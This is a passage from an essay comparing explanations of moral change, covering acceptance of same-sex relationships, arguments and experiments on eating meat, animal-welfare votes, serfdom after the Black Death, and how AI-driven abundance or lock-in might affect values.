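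Wealth and wage labour are clearly not enough to make a society accept same-sex relationships. In 2019 Pew asked people in 34 countries whether society should accept homosexuality. In Sweden 94% said yes, compared with 44% in South Korea and 14% in Russia, where nearly every adult had worked for wages under the Soviet government. In the Philippines, where income per person was about a tenth of South Korea's, 73% said yes. Qatar and Kuwait are among the richest countries and outlaw sex between men, but they are weaker counterexamples because most of their wealth comes from oil and few of their citizens have had to leave their families to find work.

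South Korea also fits the material explanation better than it seems to. Among Koreans under 30, 79% thought society should accept homosexuality, compared with 23% of those over 50, many of whom grew up poor. Inglehart's theory predicts this gap in a country that got rich quickly. Russia and the Philippines are harder for him to explain. Strimling told Nautilus that his process "can't work unless people are actually discussing it", and Russia has restricted such discussion by law since 2013. But a government that bans favourable talk about gay people usually attacks them in other ways too, so official hostility may have shaped Russian opinion as much as the lack of arguments has.

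In Taiwan, public opinion changed after the law did. In a 2018 referendum, 72% of voters voted to keep marriage between a man and a woman. The legislature legalized same-sex marriage the following year anyway, because the constitutional court had ordered it to. In government polls, support for same-sex marriage rose from 37% in 2018 to 60% in 2021. By then people had seen same-sex couples marry, while the economy and the arguments had changed little.

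## The treatment of animals raised for food

The case against eating meat tests whether a moral argument can succeed when people have a strong reason to resist it. To act on it, nearly everyone who hears it would have to give up something they enjoy every day, whereas most people who came to accept same-sex marriage gave up nothing.

### Singer's argument

Peter Singer, who thinks reasoning has gradually led people to consider the interests of more kinds of beings, published the best-known version of the argument in *Animal Liberation* in 1975. It runs roughly as follows.

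1. A being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering.
2. Equal interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them. Species is no better a reason than race or sex for discounting someone's pain.
3. Pigs, cows and chickens can suffer.
4. Factory farms make them suffer a great deal, for instance by keeping hens in cages too small for them to spread their wings.
5. Most people in rich countries can be healthy without these farms' products, so what they gain from them is mainly taste, convenience and a lower price.
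6. Those interests are smaller than the animals' interest in not suffering, so it is wrong to buy the products.

Much of the philosophical dispute concerns the second step, the principle of equal consideration of interests. The principle allows people to treat animals differently from humans where their interests differ. A pig, for example, has no interest in voting. Singer also does not hold that killing a chicken is as bad as killing a person with plans for the future. He defends the principle by pointing out that infants also lack the abilities critics use to exclude animals, such as language, yet everyone counts infants' pain. Some philosophers reply that morality consists of rules that rational people would agree to for their mutual benefit, and animals cannot agree to anything. Infants can't either, so these philosophers need a separate reason to protect infants.

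The argument does not require the full principle. The philosopher James Rachels claimed only that enjoying the taste of meat is not a good enough reason for causing so much suffering. Someone could accept this even if they gave a pig's pain a tenth of the weight of a person's.

Half a century after Singer's book, people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, about nine in ten of them chickens, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Estimates of the number of farmed fish killed in 2019 range from 78 to 171 billion. The world's meat supply is about 45 kg per person a year, roughly twice the 1961 level, and the American supply is over 120 kg. In 2023 Gallup found that 4% of Americans called themselves vegetarian, compared with 6% in 1999, and 1% called themselves vegan.

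India is the main exception, with 39% of adults telling the Pew Research Center in 2019–20 that they were vegetarian. Hindu and Jain teachings against harming animals are a better explanation than poverty, because few people in Pakistan or Bangladesh, which are also poor, avoid meat by choice. Ideas about caste and purity also played a part.

### Teaching students about meat

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, 2020) tested whether the argument changes what people buy. They studied 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. About half the discussion groups read an article by Rachels and debated it for fifty minutes, with an optional film about factory farms. The others did the same with an article by Singer on giving to charity.

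About a week later, 43% of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Schwitzgebel had predicted no change in purchases, while Cokelet and Singer had predicted a drop.

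A second measure showed no effect. Students received $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, and in both groups 90% of those who used one bought meat or fish. But only a third of the students used their vouchers, and an effect as large as the one in the receipts would have lowered the 90% by only two or three percentage points, too little to detect in such a small sample.

The charity group read Singer's article, which argues that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries when it could save a life. Yet these students were less likely than the meat group to say they would avoid spending large amounts on luxuries. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the article may have annoyed the students or made the sacrifice more vivid. Students can act on Rachels's argument by ordering a different lunch, which is a smaller change than Singer's argument would require.

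All the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, so students may have been copying people they liked. The same three researchers tested this in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), with 730 students and mostly non-vegetarian assistants. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%. Among the 113 students with usable receipts, the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51% to 42%, while it barely changed in a comparison group. The fall was similar whether or not the assistant was a vegetarian. Half the groups also watched the film, which made no difference to opinion but may have affected purchases. The share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51% to 37% among students who saw the film and from 50% to 47% among those who did not. The smaller drop could be due to chance.

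Students who changed their opinion did not necessarily change what they ate. After the second experiment, those who agreed that factory-farmed meat is unethical still bought meat in 35% of their larger purchases, compared with 50% for the rest. Professional ethicists show a similar gap between opinion and behavior. Faunalytics' *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat?* describes a survey in which almost 60% of ethicists thought eating meat was wrong, compared with about 20% of professors outside philosophy, but the two groups differed much less in their eating habits.

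### Which reasons last

The longest follow-up comes from Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante (2023), in *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years*. They assigned 213 students at Occidental College in Los Angeles to hear a fifty-minute talk about either meat or another subject, then tracked more than 100,000 meals. Students who heard the talk on meat cut the share of their meals containing meat by 5.6 percentage points relative to the control group, and the effect showed no sign of reversing over three years. Schwitzgebel and colleagues, however, describe the same team's first-year results as fading by the end of the year. The three-year estimate adjusts for who was eating on campus and when, which may account for the difference.

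The talk spent about 25 minutes on climate change and 20 on health, so although it shows that reasons can have a lasting effect on what people eat, it did not test Singer's reasons. *Changing Hearts and Plates* (Haile, Jalil and colleagues, 2021), by the same researchers, came closer to testing those. It used pamphlets about animal welfare, tracked about 200,000 meals, and found small reductions among some students in the first semester but no significant overall effect in the long term. However, a pamphlet is much easier to ignore than a class.

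Green, Smith and Mathur (2025) combined 41 randomised studies with about 87,000 participants in *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, about the same as that of the doorstep conversations about immigrants that included stories. Appeals to animal welfare averaged only 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Correcting for journals' preference for positive results reduced the overall average to 0.01. The analysis includes the Occidental studies but neither of the Riverside experiments, and many of its estimates come from leaflets and other printed material. It suggests that brief appeals hardly change what people eat, while the Riverside results suggest that discussion can have somewhat more effect, at least among Californian students.

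Mackie credits pledges with ending footbinding, but their record in reducing meat consumption is mixed. In *The "Eat Less Meat" one-month challenge*, French students who pledged to eat less meat cut down more than a control group during the month, but three months later both groups had cut down equally.

### The meat paradox

Most people dislike hurting animals but like eating them, a conflict psychologists call the "meat paradox." People can ease it by giving up meat or by deciding that the animals they eat do not feel very much.

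In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (2010), Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian gave people dried beef or dried nuts to eat, then asked about their moral views. Those who ate the beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals and gave a cow a lower moral status. In *Don't mind meat?* (2012), Brock Bastian and colleagues found that people attribute less mind to animals they consider suitable to eat. This alone proves little, since people may prefer to eat animals they already think have less of a mind. But meat eaters also attributed less mind to animals on their way to slaughter than to animals grazing in a field. In a third study, the researchers asked some people to eat gourmet beef and others to eat an apple, according to *Who Denies Animal Mind in Response to the Meat Paradox?* (2024). Participants attributed less mind to food animals when they expected to eat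 meat shortly.

*Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (2024), by a different team, repeated the first two of these studies with larger samples and confirmed their results. It did not repeat the third, which is the most direct evidence that an incentive can change a belief. The effects are also small, immediate shifts in questionnaire answers, and nobody has shown that such shifts produce a culture's view of animals.

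If they do, the mirror model gains a psychological process it has mostly lacked, one that makes people's beliefs follow their interests. But the same studies suggest that people already accept part of Singer's argument, since a person who thought animal suffering did not matter would have no need to deny that animals suffer. Meat eaters seem to resist the third step, that animals can suffer, because they find it hard to reject the idea that suffering matters.

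### Voting for dearer eggs

People who won't change their own shopping have often voted to change everyone's.

| Place and year | Proposal | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, 2002 | Ban crates in which pregnant pigs cannot turn round | 55% |
| Arizona, 2006 | Ban such crates for pigs and calves | 62% |
| California, 2008 | Give hens, pigs and calves room to turn round | 63% |
| Massachusetts, 2016 | Ban tight cages and crates, and most sales from farms that use them | 78% |
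| California, 2018 | Set minimum space, and ban sales from farms that provide less | 63% |
| Switzerland, 2022 | End factory farming within 25 years, including for imports | 37% |
| Denver, 2024 | Close the city's slaughterhouse | 36% |
| Sonoma County, California, 2024 | Phase out large livestock farms | 15% |

The measures that passed raised prices, as opponents had warned. The economists Conner Mullally and Jayson Lusk estimated that eggs in three Californian markets cost about 22% more over roughly the first two years of the new rules, though the increase had shrunk to about 9% by the end of that period. The price of pork covered by the 2018 measure later rose by about 20%. Yet cage-free eggs had only a small share of the market in 2008, so many Californians must have voted to ban the cages used to produce the eggs they bought.

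This need not be hypocrisy. One shopper who pays extra does very little for hens, while a law makes everybody pay and changes millions of cages. Unlike a family deciding about footbinding, a shopper can always save money by buying the cheaper eggs, however many others have given them up. A pledge to stop buying them is therefore unlikely to hold unless a law backs it.

These votes are evidence against simple self-interest, and unlike the Riverside results they come from millions of ordinary adults. But the added cost was small, about $6 a year for a 9% price increase if a dozen eggs cost $3 and a person eats 280 eggs a year. The three proposals that threatened whole farms or slaughterhouses all failed, though local jobs were also at stake in Denver and Sonoma. Voters in these places accepted better treatment for animals at a price they could bear but refused to endanger the supply of meat,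 much as the affordability model predicts.

### Whales and horses

If the affordability model is right, concern about a practice should grow once people have a cheap substitute for it. Whale oil is a popular example because kerosene replaced it in lamps from the 1860s, but few people decided after the switch that killing whales was wrong. Companies found new uses for the oil, including soap and margarine, and built faster ships with explosive harpoons. Whalers killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century, far more than in the nineteenth.

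A mass movement to save the whales began only around 1970. By then other oils had replaced whale oil in nearly all its uses, and whalers had almost wiped out several species. Campaigners also gave the public a new view of whales as intelligent animals that sang to one another. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted by 25 to 7 to suspend commercial whaling. Most of the countries in favour had no whaling industry to lose, while Japan and Norway, which did, voted against. A cheap substitute seems to have made concern for whales easier, but it was not enough on its own, since the ban came more than a century after kerosene began to replace whale oil in lamps.

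Concern for draught horses came before machines replaced them. Britain outlawed cruelty to horses and cattle in 1822, when it still depended on them to move goods and plough fields. Henry Bergh founded the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals in 1866 and spent much of his time stopping drivers from beating and overloading horses. The United States still had about 26 million horses and mules around 1920. But these reformers wanted people to treat working horses better, not to stop working them, and owners had their own reasons to keep a valuable animal healthy. Stronger demands came after tractors and trucks had replaced horses. In 1998 Californians, few of whom ate horse meat, voted to ban the slaughter of horses for human food.

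### If substitutes become cheaper than meat

Plant-based products usually cost more than the meat they imitate, and companies sell meat grown from animal cells only in tiny quantities. A substitute could become cheaper than meat and taste just as good, through ordinary competition or the abundance that AI might produce.

Under the mirror model, people would eat less meat, no longer have a reason to deny that animals suffer, and come to condemn factory farming within a generation or so, even where nobody campaigned against it. The meat-paradox experiments support this prediction, but the history of whaling after kerosene came into use counts against it.

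The affordability model predicts the same change only where people make the moral argument. In a country with cheap substitutes and no campaigners, people might switch products as they switched lamp oils, and still eat real meat at weddings without guilt. But cheap substitutes would make campaigners more successful, and voters might then pass the kind of ban that the Swiss rejected.

In the selection model, giving up meat would spread because it saved households money, but households could give it up without believing that eating it is wrong. The model therefore gives the firmest prediction about diets and the weakest about values.

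If moral argument can change values independently of material conditions, we would expect public opinion to keep turning against factory farming before substitutes become cheap, and people to accept growing costs to end it. The welfare votes are a modest step in that direction. Animals cannot vote, strike or speak for themselves, so the argument would have to succeed by persuading people who gain nothing from it.

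Governments may also intervene in the market. Italy banned meat grown from cells in 2023, and Florida and Alabama did so in 2024, partly to protect farmers. If such laws spread, this meat might never be sold widely enough to change people's views about raising animals for food.

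## What the cases have in common and where they differ

No two of the six cases have the same results on all five tests. In the table, "survey values" means the priorities and moral opinions that Inglehart and others have tracked across countries.

| Test | British slavery | Footbinding | Women's work and sex | Survey values | Same-sex relationships | Farm animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What came first? | Opinion, while the trade was growing | Cheap yarn, at least in villages | Contraception, then behaviour, then opinion | Security, though perhaps not for religion | Wage labour, by generations | Opinion, while meat is still cheaper than substitutes |
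| Similar conditions, different values? | Yes: Britain and the Netherlands | Unclear | Yes: Switzerland lagged behind poorer countries on the vote | Yes: Canada and Hong Kong | Yes: Sweden and South Korea | Yes: India and Pakistan |
| Had the argument failed before? | Yes, from 1791 to 1805 | Yes, throughout the 1800s | Yes: Britain in 1867, Switzerland in 1959 | No data | Yes: Germany from 1897 | Yes, and on meat it mostly still fails |
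| Did people pay for the change? | Yes, by one estimate 1.8% of national income a year | Little, once yarn was cheap | Men lost legal power over wives | No data | Hardly anything | A little, for eggs and pork |
| Did a value outlive its conditions? | Partly: no slaves, but indentured labour | The old value did, for some years | The old value did, for generations | Not yet known | Conditions have not reversed | Conditions have not reversed |

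In every case that can be checked, the argument that eventually won had already failed at least once. Argument alone is therefore not enough. Every other explanation predicts that too, so the earlier failures don't help to choose between them, but the other four rows of the table do.

With footbinding and premarital sex, parents were deciding about their own daughters. The material change came first, and opinion followed, sometimes grudgingly. With slavery and farm animals, people were judging harm to strangers or to other species, and many condemned it while it was still profitable. This difference makes some sense, because a mother could see when spinning stopped earning money, but a Sheffield cutler would not have learned about conditions on a slave ship through his work, so campaigners had to tell him. Six cases are far too few to establish a general rule.

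Similar conditions went with different values in five of the six columns, which is strong evidence against the mirror model. But this doesn't show that argument made the difference. Religious teaching, for example, better explains vegetarianism in India.

The values that have clearly outlasted the conditions that produced them are old ones, such as ideas about wives in societies that farmed with ploughs. These values survived through upbringing, with little help from argument. Nobody knows whether the newer values would last as well if the conditions behind them disappeared.

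### What a value costs

The row on sacrifice suggests a compromise. Material conditions may mostly determine how much a society must sacrifice for a value, while argument affects when it makes the sacrifice, which direction it takes and who joins in. Britain gave up a trade it could afford to lose, and Californians accepted more expensive eggs, but the Swiss refused to end factory farming. A small sacrifice was not enough to change values by itself, since whale oil had cheap replacements for about a century before campaigners turned many people against whaling.

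The American Civil War killed more than 600,000 people and ended slavery in the South, but it is a weak counterexample because most northerners went to war in 1861 to preserve the Union. Few of them would have chosen abolition in advance if they had known how many people would die.

A bigger difficulty is that moral views partly determine how much people must give up to make a change. If abolitionists had convinced Parliament that nobody could own a person, taxpayers would have owed the slave owners nothing. Campaigners can also reduce the burden by organising pledges, or by getting a law passed that spreads it over everyone. So a historian can't work out the burden from economic conditions first and consider the moral arguments afterwards.

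It is also easy to call a sacrifice affordable once people have made it. The compromise would be in doubt if a poor country gave up one of its main sources of income on moral grounds, but none of the six cases is like that.

### Reason and the widening circle

Singer set out his theory of moral progress in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He argued that evolution gave people concern for their relatives and for those who return favours. But people who live in groups also have to justify themselves to each other, and "it is good for me" does not persuade others. Once they appeal to reasons that others could accept, they find no good reason to limit their concern to one group, so it spreads from the tribe to the nation, to all humans and finally to animals. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator that carries people further than they meant to go.

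The psychologist Steven Pinker borrowed the escalator metaphor in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) to help explain a long decline in violence. He pointed to the spread of printing and schooling, and to rising scores on tests of abstract reasoning during the twentieth century. He also credited strong governments, trade and the growing influence of women, so reasoning is only part of his explanation.

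Hanno Sauer's *Moral Teleology* (2023) reports Michael Huemer's objection that a man who protects only his own tribe contradicts himself only if he already accepts that tribe makes no moral difference. Logic can't establish that premise, though Huemer thinks people can recognise it as a moral truth. Consistency also doesn't determine whether the man should protect every tribe or none. Similarly, if there is no relevant difference between my lawn and yours, I could mow both or neither.

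Defenders of slavery took advantage of this. By Elizabeth Anderson's account, which Sauer summarises, when abolitionists objected to chains, the defenders pointed to similar practices in the army. They answered objections to the slaves' dependence by pointing to wives, and objections to beatings by pointing to children. People could have taken these comparisons as reasons to treat soldiers, wives and children better, but few did at the time.

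The best support for Singer's theory comes from the Riverside classes, where students who discussed the ethics of meat bought less of it. Pinker's emphasis on literacy fits British abolition, which followed decades of pamphlets and newspapers, better than it fits footbinding, which China's most literate families practiced for centuries.

Arguments may have an effect even when nobody means them sincerely. Sauer gives the example of men who said they kept women out of politics to protect them. When it turned out that women without political rights were more exposed to abuse, these men had to drop their excuse or change their position. This could help explain why old arguments sometimes succeed late, since opponents first have to commit to reasons that later fail.

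### Safety and threat

Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), think people can develop either a narrow morality or an inclusive one, depending on their surroundings. Signs of danger, such as disease, hunger or hostile neighbours, make people favour their own group. Safe conditions allow wider concern, as in the affordability model. Sauer accepts most of their account of how concern shrinks but complains that they say much less about what makes it grow.

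Several details of the cases fit the view that moral reform is easier when people feel secure. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, during a war, but only after Trafalgar had removed most of the danger of invasion. British disapproval of homosexuality rose when people were frightened of AIDS.

Buchanan and Powell add that concern can also shrink when demagogues persuade people that they are in danger, whether or not they are. Without this addition, their theory could not explain why Republicans turned against same-sex marriage after 2022 while Democrats, who lived in the same country, did not. The addition is realistic, but it makes the theory harder to refute and less dependent on material conditions. If people can talk others into feeling threatened, persuasion can change values while conditions stay the same.

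### Making the powerful listen

John Newton, who wrote "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships in his youth. He was a devout Christian and saw nothing wrong with the work. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he looked back on it in horror only once abolitionists had begun to seriously challenge the trade. Anderson opens a lecture with his story because she thinks power corrupts moral reasoning, leading people who can enforce their wishes to confuse what they want with what is right.

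Agnes Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* gives the Enlightenment writer Condorcet as an example of a subtler failure. Condorcet accepted that human rights ruled out slavery. But he imagined that people freed at once would form vengeful mobs, and that their masters could teach them to use freedom responsibly, so he wanted emancipation to be gradual. He distorted the facts rather than reject the principle, much as meat eaters do when they decide that cows don't feel very much.

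Anderson's remedy is organised protest by the people who suffer the harm. She writes that the powerful "won't really listen to reason" while they can routinely enforce their desires. Strikes, boycotts and escapes take away some of that power. They also provide evidence, because people who organise and fight for their freedom are hard to dismiss as unfit for it. On this view, moral argument is still needed, and leverage helps get the powerful to listen to it.

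The campaigns for women's suffrage and gay rights fit this well. British abolition fits less well, as Tam argues, because enslaved people did not take part in it equally or directly. Nearly all its organisers, petitioners and boycotters were white Britons, and she thinks they acted largely to restore their nation's honour. She somewhat understates the part black people played. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, toured Britain with his bestselling autobiography from 1789. The revolts in Saint-Domingue and Jamaica were also protests by the people harmed, though they took place across the Atlantic from Parliament.

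Anderson also thinks people learn by trying new arrangements, which she calls experiments in living. In a passage Sauer quotes, she says about 95% of the world's people once worked under some form of compulsion, so an economy of free workers looked risky. Sauer says the comparison between Jamaica's free sugar workers and Cuba's slaves helped to show that such an economy could work. Jamaica is a strange example, since free-grown sugar could not compete with slave-grown sugar on price.

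But the result depended on who was judging. White observers blamed laziness when freed people refused long hours on the plantations, but many freed people were growing food for themselves and spending time with their families. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) argues that freed people's disputes over their terms of work were critical in shaping what others understood freedom to mean. These experiments cannot explain Britain's 1833 decision, because most of them came after it.

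The philosopher Philip Kitcher (2022) distinguishes two obstacles to progress. In problems of exclusion, oppressed people complain and others ignore them. In problems of false consciousness, the oppressed accept their society's judgment and don't complain. Slavery was mainly a problem of exclusion, because enslaved people had resisted from the beginning. Footbinding was closer to false consciousness, because women who had gone through it did it to their daughters.

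According to Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, Kitcher's solution is to ask what people would agree to in an ideal conversation that included everyone's perspective. He thinks this method would have sped up past reforms. The cases give some reason to doubt this, because members of Parliament heard detailed evidence about the slave trade for years before they banned it.

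Animals are the hardest test for both philosophers because they can't organise or join a conversation. Progress on their behalf has been slow, as Anderson would expect, but voters have still banned cages for hens. Protest by those harmed seems to speed up a change of values but isn't necessary for it.

### Progress by cultural evolution

Sauer's own theory is that moral norms evolve as they pass from one generation to the next, and that the process favours improvement. If parents teach their children always to wear a top hat at dinner and never to blow their noses on the tablecloth, the children are more likely to keep the second rule because disgust supports it. Sauer thinks the promise of equal treatment has a similar appeal, especially to people at the bottom of society. Laws and other institutions then preserve what people have learned, so later generations don't need to be kinder by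 nature.

Taiwan supports the part about institutions, since public opinion there shifted in favor of same-sex marriage after the law changed. The claim about direction is more doubtful. Disgust has also helped sustain hostility to gay people and lower castes. Cultural evolution can also spread harmful practices very effectively, as when footbinding spread through Chinese society by imitation for centuries.

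Sauer lists five drivers of moral change: material conditions, new forms of social organisation, knowledge, social movements and experiments in living. The list is sensible and leaves out little. But he doesn't say how much each one matters, so his theory can fit every column of the table without predicting, for example, that Britain would have a mass movement against slavery and the Netherlands would not.

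Bina (2023), in *Agency in Progress*, objects that theories like Sauer's treat serious moral decline as almost impossible and give too little credit to individuals. He notes that nationalist, authoritarian and xenophobic movements have gained strength in the past decade, and thinks moral gains can be lost if people stop defending them.

### Serfdom after the Black Death

The Black Death provides a check from outside the six cases. From 1347 the plague killed between a third and a half of Europe's people within a few years, leaving plenty of land but too few people to work it. Serfdom then declined in western Europe, but east of the Elbe lords tied their peasants more tightly to the land.

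The economist Evsey Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, explained why a shortage of workers might lead to bondage. Any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can exist together, but not all three. If both land and peasants are free, each family can farm for itself, and no landlord can live off rent. If a government wants a class of landowners who don't work, it has to stop the peasants from leaving.

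Russia was his main example. Moscow was at war in the west for about half the years from 1492 to 1595, and it paid its soldiers in estates because it could not raise enough tax. Meanwhile, peasants were leaving for newly conquered land along the Volga. Russian peasants were free to move in 1550 but were serfs a hundred years later.

Domar also worked out when a landowner would free his workers voluntarily. Let *P* be what a worker produces and *W* what it costs to keep him, with *f* for free workers and *s* for serfs or slaves. Freeing them pays only if

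*P*f − *P*s > *W*f − *W*s.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a free worker produces 100 and earns 60, while a serf produces 70 and costs 20. The owner keeps 40 from the free worker and 50 from the serf, so he prefers serfs even though they produce less. If the population grows until free workers accept 30, he keeps 70 from each of them and no longer gains from bondage. Better technology may not have this effect, because it can raise wages as much as output. Domar observed that American planters used better methods than Russian landlords and defended slavery more fiercely.

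By Domar's theory, England should therefore have gone back to serfdom after the plague, and he admitted that the theory was of little value there. He wondered whether landowners had switched to sheep, which need few workers, but wool exports fell by more than a quarter between 1350 and 1400. He then turned to a political explanation, that landowners who had lost many peasants wanted to attract other landowners' peasants, so they had no common interest in stopping peasants from moving.

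Other historians had argued that scarcity helps workers, because peasants could leave for empty farms or for towns. In 1976 the historian Robert Brenner rejected both views, according to Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018). He reasoned that the shortage couldn't explain either freedom or bondage if it could be followed by freedom in one place and bondage in another. He thought the outcome depended on the balance of power between lords and peasants. Western villages had learned to act together over centuries of defending common land and fixed rents. In the east, lords had directed much of the settlement, and villages were weaker.

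Brenner probably went too far in dismissing scarcity. Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right?*, studied 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757 and found that, overall, lords demanded more forced labour where there was more land per worker. All these villages were in one serf society where lords already had the upper hand, so the study fits a combined account in which politics determines whether lords can coerce and scarcity affects how much they do. The contrast between east and west is also less neat than Brenner's argument suggests, because eastern serfdom hardened mostly after 1500, long after the plague.

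None of this shows that moral argument freed anybody. In 1525 German peasants demanded an end to serfdom, arguing that Christ had redeemed the lowly as well as the great, and the princes crushed their revolt. Evidence against the mirror model may therefore show the influence of power rather than of moral argument. Brenner, a Marxist, would have counted class power as part of the economic structure.

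### Reforms that later generations regret

Most readers in rich countries now approve of nearly all the changes in the six cases. This could distort the comparison, because people tend to remember the good arguments for reforms they like and to attribute changes they dislike to propaganda or fear. *What Is Moral Progress?* concedes that any list of moral improvements is provisional and may include some that turn out not to be improvements. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, suggests instead judging the process behind a change, by whether it reduced bias or tested a new arrangement in practice.

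The campaigners for Prohibition in the United States, like the abolitionists, came largely from Protestant churches, and they used pledges, petitions and women's organisations. They won a constitutional ban on alcohol that took effect in 1920. Voters tried it, disliked the results and repealed it in 1933, when the government also badly needed the tax on drink. By Anderson's standard, the repeal counts as learning. The episode also shows that a moral campaign can change the law without lastingly changing most people's views.

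Rich societies have also reversed earlier moral gains. Between 1890 and 1908, while the United States was becoming the world's leading industrial power, its southern states took the vote from most black men. Nazi Germany reversed another gain by using forced labour. The growth of factory farming made most farm animals' lives worse as farm owners and their customers got richer.

Eugenics is the most awkward case for theories that reason or wealth widens people's concern. Doctors, economists and social reformers argued in moral terms that preventing "unfit" people from having children would reduce suffering. More than thirty American states passed sterilisation laws, and doctors sterilised over 60,000 people under them. The people affected had almost no say, so the process fails Anderson's test. Sweden sterilised about as many under laws it introduced in 1934 and kept until the mid-1970s. Many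 of these patients agreed only under pressure, even though Sweden had become one of the richest and safest countries in the world.

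## What each explanation predicts if AI settles the material conditions

Sweden's sterilisation laws show that a rich and safe society can adopt values that later generations condemn, though Sweden eventually dropped them. If AI systems one day grew the food, ran the factories and designed the medicines, material conditions might be settled for good, and anyone who thinks values follow those conditions would expect values to settle too. Whether that is right depends on what "settled" means.

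### Three meanings of "settled"

Settling the material conditions could mean that scarcity ends, so everybody has food, housing, medical care and physical safety whatever they believe. It could mean that technology reaches its limits and stops changing, a state often called technological maturity. Or it could mean that output no longer depends on human work and values, so a country produces just as much whether its people are hard-working or idle, equal or unequal.

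Any one of these can happen without the others. Even if technology reached a point where it could not be improved, billions of people could still be poor if a few people owned it. Oil states have come fairly close to the third meaning for their own citizens while technology kept changing.

The mirror model predicts that values will stop changing soon after conditions do, in any of the three senses. The other theories' predictions are more varied.

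| Theory | Scarcity ends | Technology stops changing | Output needs no human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Slower change, through births and imitation | Change until the best-suited values have spread, then a halt | Drift |
| Security | A last rise, then a plateau | A plateau if people are secure | Depends on who gets the output |
| Affordability | Faster change | Change continues, but stalls on costly reforms | Faster change, if people can still act on their conclusions |

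In Morris's version, selection works through rewards. If nobody can go hungry, a value can no longer ruin the people who hold it, and much of the selection pressure disappears. But values can still spread through differences in birth rates. Suppose 1% of a population have four surviving children per couple, everyone else has two, and all the children keep their parents' values. The ratio of the first group to the rest doubles every generation, so the group becomes a majority in just under seven generations, or about 165 years. Poverty used to limit such growth, but abundance would remove that limit, at least until population growth made resources scarce again.

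If technology stops changing, the rewards remain but stop changing too. Values would go on changing until the ones best suited to the final technology had spread. In the earlier illustration, with a 10% advantage per generation, this took 2,400 years. These values would not have to be the best available. Footbinding lasted for centuries because no family could gain by stopping alone, and many customs of that kind could persist after technology stops changing.

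Once output needs no human work, productive values no longer help a society outgrow its neighbours. Human values may then drift, meaning that they change without being guided by selection or reasons. In a population of a million, half of whom hold some value, suppose each young person copies one older person chosen at random. The share holding the value typically moves by about 0.05 percentage points in a generation and 0.16 in ten, because the chance gains and losses nearly cancel out. If everyone instead copies one of the same hundred celebrities, who are a random sample of the population, the share typically moves by 5 points in a generation and about 15 in ten. A large society therefore drifts quickly only if most people take their opinions from a few sources. Values may also hardly change for a long time, as with Saudi Arabia's restrictions on women during its decades of oil wealth.

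In the security theory, people's values depend on how safe they feel growing up. Ending scarcity should therefore produce one last shift towards freedom and self-expression. Automation alone might not produce even that, because a family living on payments it neither earns nor controls could feel less secure than one with a modest wage. Buchanan and Powell would add that demagogues can frighten people who are in no danger.

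The affordability model predicts the most change, because plenty gives people time to think and makes it easier to act on what they decide. A halt in technology would matter less, since moral arguments don't depend on new technology. Between about 500 BCE and 1500 CE, technology changed slowly by modern standards, yet Buddhism, Christianity and Islam each won converts across much of a continent. Most of the converts kept farming values about kings and wives, however, which supports Morris's view. A halt would also end the supply of cheaper substitutes. If real meat were still cheaper than every imitation when invention stopped, campaigners against factory farming would have much less hope of success under the affordability model.

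### If the old stop dying

The plateau in the security theory comes from cohort replacement, so it depends on how long people live. Suppose adults live for 60 adult years and every cohort is the same size. In the older cohorts 30% support some value, and in every cohort that reaches adulthood from now on 70% do. After *t* years, a share *t*/60 of all adults belong to the new cohorts, so for the first 60 years

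support = 30 + 40 × *t*/60 per cent.

Support reaches 50% after 30 years and 70% after 60, when the last of the old cohorts has gone. It then stays at 70%, because each new cohort is just like the one it replaces.

Now suppose that medicine abolishes death in year 30. The result depends on whether people go on having children.

| Year | Ordinary lives | No deaths or births after year 30 | No deaths after year 30, births continue |
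|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 30 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 70% | 50% | 57% |
| 90 | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| 120 | 70% | 50% | 62% |

In the middle column, a society halfway through a change in values stays there permanently. In the last column, support keeps rising slowly, but it reaches 62% by year 120 only if the population grows to two and a half times its size in that time.

The example assumes that nobody changes their mind, and small departures from this assumption matter a great deal. If one in a hundred of the remaining opponents became supporters each year, and nobody went the other way, support in the society without births or deaths would pass 70% after another 51 years. That is only slightly slower than change through generational replacement. The assumption would have been badly wrong for American opinion on same-sex marriage, but it would be closer to the truth for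 the many survey questions on which Kiley and Vaisey found that adults' views had settled.

### How AI could keep values in place

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues in detail that values could stop changing. He thinks history could settle after a long period of change, as a roulette ball does. This is his reply to opponents who say that history has always been in flux, so nothing anyone does now will matter in the distant future. Past rulers failed to control the distant future because they died, could not choose their successors' values and had no institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. New inventions, floods, rebels and foreign armies then disrupted what they left behind. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove nearly all of these obstacles within decades.

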